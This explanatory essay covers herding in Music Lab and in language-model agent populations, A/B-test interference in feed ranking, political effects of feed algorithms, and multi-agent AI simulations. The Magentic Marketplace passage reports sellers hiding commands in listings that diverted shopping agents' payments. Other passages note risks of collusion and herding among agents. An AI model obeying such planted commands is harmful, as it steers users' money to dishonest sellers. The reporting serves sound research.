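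Suppose 15 percent of people would choose option A without knowing what others chose, but 95 percent of the first group happen to choose it. If each later group's probability of choosing A is midway between 15 percent and A's current share, 55 percent of the second group choose it. With groups of equal size, A's overall share drops to 75 percent, so 45 percent of the third group choose it, and its share eventually returns to 15 percent. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, the probability of drawing red always equals red's current share, so the share doesn't tend to return to any particular value. Whether an early lead fades therefore depends on a measurable quantity, people's *response function*, which gives the probability that they choose an option at each level of popularity.

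Van de Rijt split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the song ranking by people who had seen no download counts. The later half matched that ranking better in 15 of the 16 worlds. In worlds that showed the songs in a random grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about as high as it would have been without social influence. In worlds that showed them in a ranked list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still below the 0.75 expected without social influence.

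In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested a much larger disturbance. They swapped the songs' download counts so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular, and so on down the list. Most songs with falsely high counts became more popular, but the market as a whole did not settle into the false order. Van de Rijt's reanalysis shows that the best song had caught up with the worst by the second half of the later visits, with 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

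Van de Rijt also ran an experiment with 5,068 people who each answered seven questions, such as which of two wallpapers they preferred. The less popular answer to each question started with a false lead of about 93 percent but lost it every time. However, when people could choose only between the answers that two earlier participants had given, the less popular answer took over for two of the seven questions. Lock-in is therefore more likely when popularity determines what people can see or choose.

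These corrections apply to the order of the songs, but differences in their market shares may last much longer. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the ranked list from 2,500 listens to 100,000, unpredictability fell only from 29 to 20 percent.

### Music Lab with language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in October 2026 with 13 language models. *Herding* means following other people's or agents' choices instead of one's own judgement, and a *cascade* occurs when each such choice encourages more of the same.

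Each population ran on a single model, but every agent's prompt gave it an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. An agent saw the titles of 48 new AI-generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing how often others had recommended each song. In each of sixteen other worlds, 720 agents acted one after another and saw how many recommendations each song already had. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and eight put the most recommended first. That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across all models.

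Besides unpredictability, Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world moved away from the choices of agents who saw no counts. They used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in the world and qᵢ is its share among agents who saw no counts. They added half a recommendation to every song to avoid dividing by zero. D is 0 when the two sets of shares are the same.

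The two measures can give very different results. In the naming game described earlier, single Llama 3.1 agents chose Q or M about equally often, but all 40 groups settled on M. Without the added halves, D would be log 2, or about 0.69, while U would be zero because every group made the same choice. That outcome reflected a shared bias rather than path dependence.

In the music experiment, both measures rose for every model when agents saw the counts. Average divergence was about nine times the human level when songs were in random order and four times when they were ranked. In the next table, every column of figures except the first is for the ranked list. The second-to-last column shows how closely a song's share of recommendations (or downloads, for people) matched its share without counts. The last column shows how closely its share among the first 30 participants matched its share among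 later participants.

| Population | Unpredictability, no counts | Unpredictability, ranked list | Correlation with shares without counts | Correlation between first 30 and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 30% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Five reasoning models | 6% | 37% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models | 7% | 70% | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded much less than the others. With the ranked list, outcomes for Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than for people. At the other extreme, the choices of the first 30 Gemma 3 4B agents predicted later shares almost perfectly (correlation 0.998), while the correlation with shares when agents saw no counts was only 0.12.

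Models with higher scores on a general index of capability also diverged less. The rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85 with the ranked list and −0.55 with random order, though the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. With only 13 models, the effect of reasoning is hard to separate from that of general capability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored slightly lower on the index than DeepSeek-V3.1, used without reasoning, yet its choices with the ranked list matched its independent choices much better (0.63 against 0.32). Because this is a single pair of models, it only hints that reasoning itself helps.

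Hashemi and colleagues also applied van de Rijt's test for self-correction. Unlike the human worlds, the language-model worlds showed no consistent improvement, and with the ranked list the average change was close to zero. This is less worrying for a model whose choices already matched its independent ones fairly well, because there was less to correct. Longer runs might also have shown some correction.

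Neither random variation in the models' answers nor the limit of four songs explains the herding. Making the non-reasoning models' output less random slightly increased their average divergence. Letting agents examine 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence across all models from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell only from 57 to 48 percent. Most models showed little preference for the top of a randomly ordered list, so position alone probably does not explain the results either.

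The comparison with people is much less reliable because the tasks differed. The agents read lyrics without hearing music, judged different songs, and recommended them instead of downloading them. They also had to pick exactly four, whereas people could sample as many as they liked. Even without counts, the models concentrated on fewer songs than people did, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.45 against 0.19. A fair comparison would need people to do the same task.

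Each population also used only one model, so the experiment does not show whether mixing models would weaken the cascades. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but warn that discussion between agents or rewards for agreement could make herding worse.

### What testing one agent could have shown

Tests of single agents without counts would have measured each model's preferences well, since random halves of the populations without counts differed in only about 7 percent of their recommendations. But those tests would not have shown that worlds of non-reasoning agents with a ranked list would differ by 70 percent.

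A better test would show single agents made-up counts and record what they recommend. If a song with 40 percent of past recommendations attracted at least 40 percent of new ones, even though few agents would choose it without counts, lock-in would be a real possibility. Researchers couldn't test every combination of counts for 48 songs, so they would have to assume that a few features, such as a song's share and position, matter most. They could then simulate many worlds and estimate how often each song would win.

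Neither this test nor a trial run of the whole population could reveal in advance which song will win in a particular world. Forecasting becomes much easier once the world is running, because the first 30 agents' choices predict those of the other 690 well. An operator could therefore spot an odd early leader and hide the counts for a while.

In a world of Gemma 3 4B agents, the final ranking from a single run mostly reflects the choices of the first 30 agents, though it could easily be misread as the consensus of all 720. Running the same population again from zero would probably produce a different winner.

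## Interference: why a test of a ranking change can mislead

Music Lab kept its worlds apart, so downloads in one could not affect another. A commercial platform usually has a single population of users, and its engineers test a new ranking on some of them while the rest keep the old one. *Interference* occurs when the treatment of one person or item in an experiment affects the outcomes of others. When it is strong, the test can be a poor guide to what will happen once everybody has the new ranking.

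### How platforms rank posts and test changes

Recommenders commonly work in two stages. A retrieval stage returns candidates from a large index, and a ranker puts the best ones at the top (Shen, Li and colleagues, *The Price of Isolation*, 2026). Many rankers predict how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each item, and score the item by a weighted sum of those probabilities.

The weights given to different actions can change which post ranks first. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that Facebook's internal point system in 2018 gave one point for a like, five for a reshare without text and 30 for a significant comment. Suppose a ranker orders posts by expected points. A holiday photo with a 30 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a significant comment scores 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. A post that starts arguments,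 with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a significant comment, scores 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95 and ranks first. If both actions earned one point, the photo would rank first, with 0.305 points to the other post's 0.08.

To test a change, engineers give the new ranking to a random share of users, the treatment group, and compare their average outcome with that of a control group. The company wants to know the *total treatment effect*, which is the average outcome if everyone had the new ranking minus the average if nobody did. The difference between the two groups' averages matches this effect, apart from chance, if one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Statisticians include this condition in the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA. A "unit" may be a user, a creator or a post.

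### Creators who compete for the same views

Suppose 1,000 creators with equal ranking scores share 100,000 views a day in proportion to those scores, so each gets 100. The platform then raises the scores of some randomly chosen creators by 10 percent, but the total number of views stays the same.

| Share of creators with the boost | Views per boosted creator | Views per other creator | Measured gain |
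|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109.9 | 99.9 | 10% |
| 50% | 104.8 | 95.2 | 10% |
| 90% | 100.9 | 91.7 | 10% |
| 100% | 100.0 | – | – |

In the smallest test, the ten boosted creators actually gain about 10 percent, and each of the other 990 loses a tenth of a view. When everyone has the boost, nobody gains anything. Running a larger test does not reveal the problem, because the measured gain stays at 10 percent however many creators take part. An engineer could find it by comparing tests of different sizes, since the views of each boosted creator fall from 109.9 to 104.8 as the share of creators with the boost rises to half.

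The bias can also go the other way. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) points out that a boost changes who sees an item as well as how many people do. If the extra viewers rarely engage with anything, the boosted items will look worse than they are. Correcting only for the number of viewers would not fix this error.

### Two rankings that train one model

Platforms often retrain their models on data from all users, including both groups in a test, so each algorithm learns from data that the other helped to generate. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

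This error can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a new algorithm shows people more untested videos. That alone cuts viewing by one minute a day per viewer, but the model learns from viewers' reactions which new videos are good. If everyone had the algorithm, what it learned would add three minutes a day per viewer, for a net gain of two. In a test on half the users, the model learns half as much, and both groups gain 1.5 minutes from it. Treated users end up 0.5 minutes above their starting point and control users 1.5 minutes above theirs, so the test measures a loss of one minute.

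In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that sharing data could exaggerate how often people accepted an algorithm's recommendations nearly tenfold. They also examined a real test in which a large recommender promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. Among the control countries, those whose viewing overlapped most with the treated countries watched more of the recent content. This suggests that data leaked from one group to the other, although Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

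*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform that pools its data in this way, and treats its estimates as lower bounds on the true effect. That is reasonable if the leak pushes the control group in the same direction as the treatment. In the video example, the treatment directly harms the treated group, but both groups share its benefit, so the measured loss is not a lower bound on the true effect.

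### Designs that reduce the bias

One remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own group. Another is to assign whole *clusters*, such as countries or groups of users with similar tastes, so that most of the influence stays within one group. In *two-sided randomisation*, the platform divides both viewers and creators at random, and treated viewers see only treated creators. A *switchback* test moves everybody to the new ranking for a while, then back, and compares the periods.

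Two-sided randomisation solves the boosted-creator problem. Every creator that treated viewers can see has the boost, so each still gets 100 views and the measured gain is zero. The next table applies all four designs to the untested-video example, where the true effect is a gain of two minutes. It assumes that half the users or clusters receive the new algorithm and a smaller catalogue affects both algorithms equally.

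| Design | Measured effect, minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Individual users, shared model | −1 |
| Individual users, separate training data | +0.5 |
| Clusters that supply 80% of what the model learns about their members' tastes | +1.4 |
| Viewers and creators both divided | +0.5 |
| Switchback every week, half the benefit arriving a week late | −1 |
| Switchback every four weeks, with the same delay | +1.25 |

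Separate training data gives the right sign but too small a gain, because each model learns from only half the users. Clusters come closer to the true gain, but the estimate is less precise because a platform has far fewer countries than users. The weekly switchback fails because of *carryover*, in which the effect of what the model learned the week before is counted toward the old ranking. Longer periods reduce this error, but leave fewer periods to compare and expose every user to an unproven ranking for longer.

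Two-sided randomisation can itself reduce viewing time, because it limits which creators each group of viewers can see. Shen, Li and colleagues at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, measured this effect in tests that gave every group the same ranking. When they held the share of viewers at 10 percent and cut the share of creators those viewers could see from 70 to 10 percent, viewing time for unfamiliar new content fell by 12.3 percent. In a smaller test with 2 percent of viewers and 2 percent of creators, it fell by 29.8 percent. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but such tests usually concern new content.

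Their explanation is that each viewer gets the best of fewer candidates. Suppose a viewer normally gets the best of n videos, and the test keeps a fraction p of them. If video quality follows an exponential distribution, the loss is about

ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577).

Keeping a tenth of the videos then causes a loss of 24 percent when n is 10,000 and 12 percent when it is 100 million. If quality is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few videos suit the viewer far better than nearly all the others, the loss in a large catalogue is about 1 − p^(1/α), where α is smaller for heavier tails. With α = 10, the loss is about 21 percent however large the catalogue is. Both groups have the same loss, so the comparison between them is still fair, but it applies to a platform with a tenth of the videos.

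It is harder to measure how creators slowly adapt to a ranking change. A two-sided test could in principle detect this adaptation, because treated creators have an entirely treated audience, but the test would have to run long enough for creators to notice the change and alter their work.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented this as good for users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz, who saw internal documents, found that the company was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares. In tests that August, time on the platform was down, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

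The documents also describe how publishers and political parties responded. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that autumn that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 percent. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement.

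An ordinary test on users would have missed most of this. Treated and control users see posts from the same publishers, so when those publishers start posting angrier content, both groups' feeds get worse and the difference between them changes little. Publishers also have little reason to adapt while only a small share of their audience has the new ranking.

How much Facebook's change contributed to angrier politics is uncertain. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43 percent over 15 months, but the clashes over Catalan independence at the start of that period, in autumn 2017, could explain the rise. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing since long before it existed.

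A later change provides better evidence that publishers adapt. *Platforms as Editors* (Yikang Shen, 2025) compares the online and print headlines of the same articles in eleven American newspapers and finds that the online headlines were more politically slanted. After Facebook announced in July 2022 that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content, the online headlines moved towards the print versions, although their emotional tone did not change. Shen estimates that removing the algorithm's extra weight on ideology would eliminate about 90 percent of the added slant. That estimate depends on a detailed model of readers, newspapers and Facebook, whereas Shen observed the shift after the announcement directly. A test run without an announcement may therefore miss some of the ways newspapers would respond.

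### Political amplification on Twitter

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared them with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They defined the *amplification* of a set of tweets as

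(share of ranked-feed users who saw at least one) / (share of chronological-feed users who did) − 1.

They applied this to legislators' tweets from April to August 2020. In six of seven countries, the main right-wing party was amplified significantly more than the main left-wing party. Amplification was 167 percent for the right-wing party and 43 percent for the left-wing party in Canada, and 176 and 112 percent in the United Kingdom. For individual politicians, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification.

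Both findings can be true because a party's reach counts each user once. Suppose two politicians from the same party reach the same 20 people on the chronological feed, and each reaches 30 people in an equally large group on the ranked feed. Each politician's amplification is 50 percent. If both reach the same 30 people on the ranked feed, the party's amplification is also 50 percent. If their audiences there don't overlap, the party reaches 60 people and its amplification is 200 percent.

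Huszár and colleagues state that their design violates SUTVA, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts that ranked-feed users had chosen to share. They expected this to make the groups more alike and their figures to understate the effect of ranking. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its algorithm, so the experiment changed the ranking it was testing.

The study did not establish why the right had an advantage. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. For example, a ranker that promotes tweets with many replies would favour a party whose tweets provoke more of them, even if nothing in the code concerned politics. The study also measured amplification only for the tweets politicians actually wrote, and they might write different ones if every user had a chronological feed.

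### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. The study covered 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The economist Cunningham (2023) reviewed this and two related experiments, and puts every estimated effect on hostility between parties below 0.03 standard deviations.

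One dispute concerns the control group. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) note that Facebook made 63 emergency changes during the experiment, some of them to limit false claims about voter fraud. In separate data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent in a period that overlapped with the study. Facebook's normal algorithm may therefore have compared less well with a chronological feed than the altered one did. According to Beckwith's summary in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al* (2024), Guess and colleagues replied that this limits how far the results generalise but does not invalidate them. That seems right, because random assignment still gave a fair comparison with the feed Facebook was using at the time. The limit is still serious, since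 outsiders do not know exactly what most of the changes did or when Facebook made them.

A larger difference between the experiment and a platform-wide change is that most of each participant's friends kept the ranked feed, as did nearly all of the audience that publishers were writing for. Munger, in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, argues that the largest effect of social media is probably the feedback it gives to people who produce content, and that the experiments could not measure this effect.

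Cunningham guessed that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the experiments would measure, after allowing for longer exposure, effects that pass between people and other differences. At 20 times, a measured effect of 0.03 standard deviations would become 0.6, a little over half of the 1.1 by which hostility between American parties grew in about 40 years. But Cunningham doubts that social media was the main cause, partly because hostility had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and had not risen consistently in other countries. The experiments therefore rule out large effects on individuals over a few weeks, but they don't settle the effect on the country.

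Even the effect on activity may differ between a test and a full rollout. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated giving everyone a chronological feed and found that users retweeted less on average, but more in about a third of the months it modelled.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching in both directions between the algorithmic and chronological feeds on X, formerly Twitter. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table shows how much, in percentage points, the users who switched feeds differed from those who kept the same feed.

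| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of turning it off were. Neither change significantly affected party loyalty or hostility between parties.

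The last row may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow new accounts, and those accounts stay in a user's chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. By the end, people who had switched to the algorithm would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had never switched. Because of this carryover within one person, a test of removing an algorithm does not measure the effect of having introduced it. This may partly explain the null results from the 2020 election.

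However, the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may respond differently from everyone else. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for personality.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a change to the ranking of one kind of content instead of the whole feed. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week moving such posts down in some users' feeds and up in others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees with less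 exposure and fell by 2.5 with more. The confidence intervals for both estimates only narrowly exclude zero.

The extension worked without X's cooperation and changed only the feeds of consenting participants, so people who wrote hostile posts kept almost all of their usual audience. If X moved those posts down for everybody, some authors would probably write fewer of them, which would increase the effect. Others might learn to phrase the same hostility in ways the language model failed to detect, which would weaken the effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extended this approach to five alternative rankings and found significant effects on polarisation, users' experiences and time spent on the platforms. It also changed only consenting participants' feeds, so it does not show how authors would respond if a platform changed everyone's ranking.

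### What published ranking code reveals

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media and politics, noted that important parameters and model weights were missing, as were the data. X released code for a new system on 20 January 2026. PPC Land says it ranks posts by predicted engagement, using a model instead of hand-written rules. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that the release showed that a block counts against a post and a reply counts in its favour, but not how much each counts. The trained model's internal parameters were also missing.

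A publisher can therefore learn from the code which reactions matter, but an outsider cannot use it to calculate which of two posts will rank higher. In the holiday photo example, changing the weight of a comment from 1 to 30 reversed the order. The code also becomes less informative when a trained model replaces handwritten rules, because more of the system's behaviour then depends on parameters that the company has not released.

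Publication has probably done little so far to help predict effects on the whole population. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment a few months after the 2023 release, and still had to collect posts from users' feeds to learn what the algorithm promoted. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) says that the release made it possible to audit X's ranking, but that earlier studies of what the ranking amplifies relied on observed behaviour and did not examine its internal components.

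With complete code and weights, researchers could compute exactly which feeds the ranker would produce from a fixed set of posts and user histories. That would be a component-level explanation of the ranker. But to predict what a new ranking would do to the platform, they would also need to know how users' reactions would change the model, whom people would start to follow and what publishers would write next. Facebook had all of its own code in 2018, and its staff still learned about the Polish party's negative posts from the party.

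## Populations of AI agents with different owners

When AI agents from many companies and individuals interact, nobody has the code for the whole system, whereas Facebook owned the code behind its feed. Nobody keeps a full list of the agents, their instructions are private, and the mix changes daily as owners add agents, switch models or rewrite prompts. An investigator therefore cannot copy the population and run it, even if every developer understands their own agent well.

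Most AI agents that work together today have the same owner, according to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation. Evidence about agents with different owners comes mainly from simulations and one unusual social network.

### Mixtures and copies

*Composition dependence* means that joint behaviour depends on the mix of agents, not just on how each type behaves among its own kind. Let F(p) be an average outcome, such as the price, when a share p of the agents is of type A and the rest are of type B. If the agents did not affect one another, the result would be a weighted average:

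F(p) = pF(1) + (1 − p)F(0).

Composition dependence shows up as a departure from this line. In Lee's pricing experiment, for example, average prices were lower when Claude and GPT shared a market than when either model ran every seller.

*Correlated behaviour* is the tendency of copies of one model to respond alike to the same situation, so that their errors add up instead of cancelling out. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average error of n agents varies as much as the average error of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. For 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1, this is equivalent to about ten independent agents.

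Suppose 10,000 homes each have a battery that needs an hour of charging at 5 kilowatts, and electricity is equally cheap during five hours of the night. If the homes' agents choose among those hours at random, demand rises by about 10 megawatts in each hour. If the agents are all copies that pick the first cheap hour, demand rises by 50 megawatts in that hour, even though each agent's choice is reasonable on its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, a course unit, lists preventing such correlated failures among the field's open problems.

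Copies make forecasting easier in one way, because testing one reveals a good deal about the rest. But the test has to cover the situations the group will create, as the naming game showed.

### Five defectors among 104 agents

*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how a few unusual agents affect the others. Each population had 104 agents, all running the same model, and usually five of them were instructed never to change their extreme position. In one test, pairs of agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The five extremists were instructed to always defect.

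With GPT-5.5, agents cooperated 95.4 percent of the time without extremists and 83.0 percent with them. Five of the 104 agents were extremists instructed never to cooperate, which alone would have lowered the rate to 90.8 percent. The rest of the drop, nearly two thirds of it, must have come from the other 99 agents, whose own cooperation rate fell to about 87 percent. With GLM-4.7, the overall rate fell from 77.9 to 65.4 percent, while the extremists alone would have lowered it to 74.2 percent. These calculations assume that every agent played equally often and that the extremists followed their instructions.

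The tests of opinion are much less convincing. In a simulated financial crisis, agents rated statements about bank runs and panic selling on a seven-point scale. Average ratings moved about 2.8 points towards the extremists' position whether there was one extremist or ten. Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with a survey taken before any agents had interacted, so they can't rule out that discussing the crisis would have shifted the ratings even without an extremist. A run with discussion but no extremists would test this.

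### A town where prices hardly moved

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 100 agents. The agents worked, shopped and talked, and some owned businesses and could set their prices and wages. The main runs covered two simulated weeks. In some runs, a tourist arrived every two hours on average, and in others six arrived every hour.

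| Outcome | Few tourists | 12 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Business revenue, rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 |
| Businesses making sales, out of 762 | 304 | 458 |
| Revenue per active business, rupees | 953 | 2,922 |
| Wages paid to agents, rupees | 260,389 | 267,459 |
| Menu prices that changed | 0.27% | 0.32% |

Revenue rose 4.6-fold, but the differences in wages and price changes were small and could easily be due to chance. Money given directly to agents hardly circulated either. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each and still held 96.7 percent of the money 311 simulated hours later.

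The immediate reason prices stayed fixed is that owners rarely tried to change them. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus were also sticky by design, and they did not test whether reminding owners would have changed the result. Two weeks is a short time for wages to adjust, even among people.

Replacing the model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 23 percent and changed every other outcome the researchers compared. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though that comparison used only six pairs of runs. Every run used a single model, so the experiment does not show how a mixture of models would affect the economy.

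Wealth rankings also changed more in longer runs. The correlation between agents' initial and final rankings was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after twelve, and 0.75 after 26, though only one run lasted that long. *SimCity* (2025), a simulation in which language models also acted as the government and central bank, reproduced several familiar economic patterns. The sluggishness in Lakeside is therefore unlikely to be a general feature of economies run by agents.

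### A market that favours the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes a simulated market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked about prices and amenities, and paid for an offer. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer's benefit was the value of the order minus its price, and an order had no value if it missed even one of the customer's requirements. A customer who valued a meal at $20 and paid $9 would gain $11 if the restaurant met every requirement and lose $9 otherwise.

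When a perfect search tool supplied the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search tool, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that the buying agents' bias toward the first offer contributed to this. Every model chose the first offer it received 60 to 100 percent of the time. A longer list leads some agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, which makes the first offer more likely to be a bad one. If this explanation is right, the damage comes from the combination of a long list and a buyer that favours the first offer. Models from different companies had the same bias, so mixing them would not cancel it out.

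The mix of buyers did matter for fraud. Some businesses put fake awards or hidden commands in their descriptions. These tricks almost never worked on agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden commands often diverted all payments from agents running GPT-4o and two small open models. A dishonest seller's income therefore depends on which models the customers use, something an honest competitor cannot see.

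Bansal and colleagues also warn that businesses may start to compete on speed instead of quality. This prediction is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it, because neither side learned from earlier sales. The models are also more than a year old.

### How much of Moltbook was autonomous

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to be founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity. By 29 March the site reported 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). The paper also notes that outsiders cannot tell whether an agent is autonomous or operated by a person.

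In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish agents that posted autonomously from those prompted by people. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, activates each one on a regular schedule, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any moment. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 percent with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8 percent with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear. None of the six viral episodes studied began with a clearly autonomous agent.

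These percentages are rough. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only when it finds a suitable topic will look irregular. The site also shut down for 44 hours during the two weeks that Li studied. An agent that posted every four hours except during the shutdown would score 1.02 and count as human-influenced, unless the calculation excluded that gap. The true share of autonomous agents could therefore be higher. But "autonomous" here means only that no person prompted the individual posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

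The number of agents is uncertain too. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time. Moltbook's home page later listed more than 2.8 million agents, but researchers who collected the site's data up to 29 March found 175,036. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that many agents on the site also work as personal assistants or coding tools. However, registrations are a poor guide to how many people use such assistants.

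### Much activity, little influence

Most conversation on Moltbook was shallow. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the platform's first 40 days. In 85.6 percent of conversations, no reply received a reply of its own, and 91.4 percent of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3 percent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and that no lasting leaders emerged.

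This is good evidence that large numbers of agents don't automatically form a society. Moltbook was nearly decomposable, in Simon's terms, because the links between agents were so weak.

The agents could still change their behavior at the same time. OpenClaw agents with Moltbook installed regularly fetched a checklist from the site and followed it. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist at the start of March, daily posts halved. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Agents with different owners can therefore behave alike because they read the same file, even if they hardly influence one another, and an observer who studied only their conversations would miss this cause.

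Moltbook also gave agents little reason to respond to each other, since nothing depended on a reply. In a market or a game with payoffs, other agents' choices directly affect each agent's result. The prisoner's dilemma experiment suggests that agents adjust to each other under those conditions. Dull conversation on a social network is therefore weak evidence about how agents will trade.

### Arguments about larger populations

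Several organisations expect more serious problems as agents with different owners become common. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argues that interacting agents bring new kinds of failure, including collusion, conflict, unstable dynamics and *emergent agency*, in which a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has. The foundation's course unit says researchers do not yet understand these group-level goals and abilities well. It suggests using game theory to study a few agents with much at stake, and complex systems theory to study very many agents whose individual interactions matter little.

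*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) develops a taxonomy of risks partly from imagined scenarios. Its scenario of an electricity grid run by AI agents has four patterns: herding among trading agents, tacit collusion, chaotic markets and communication that the agents develop themselves. Experiments and models in other settings have produced the first three, but a scenario cannot show how likely any of these patterns is in a real grid. That would depend on details such as how many batteries run the same software and how quickly prices respond.

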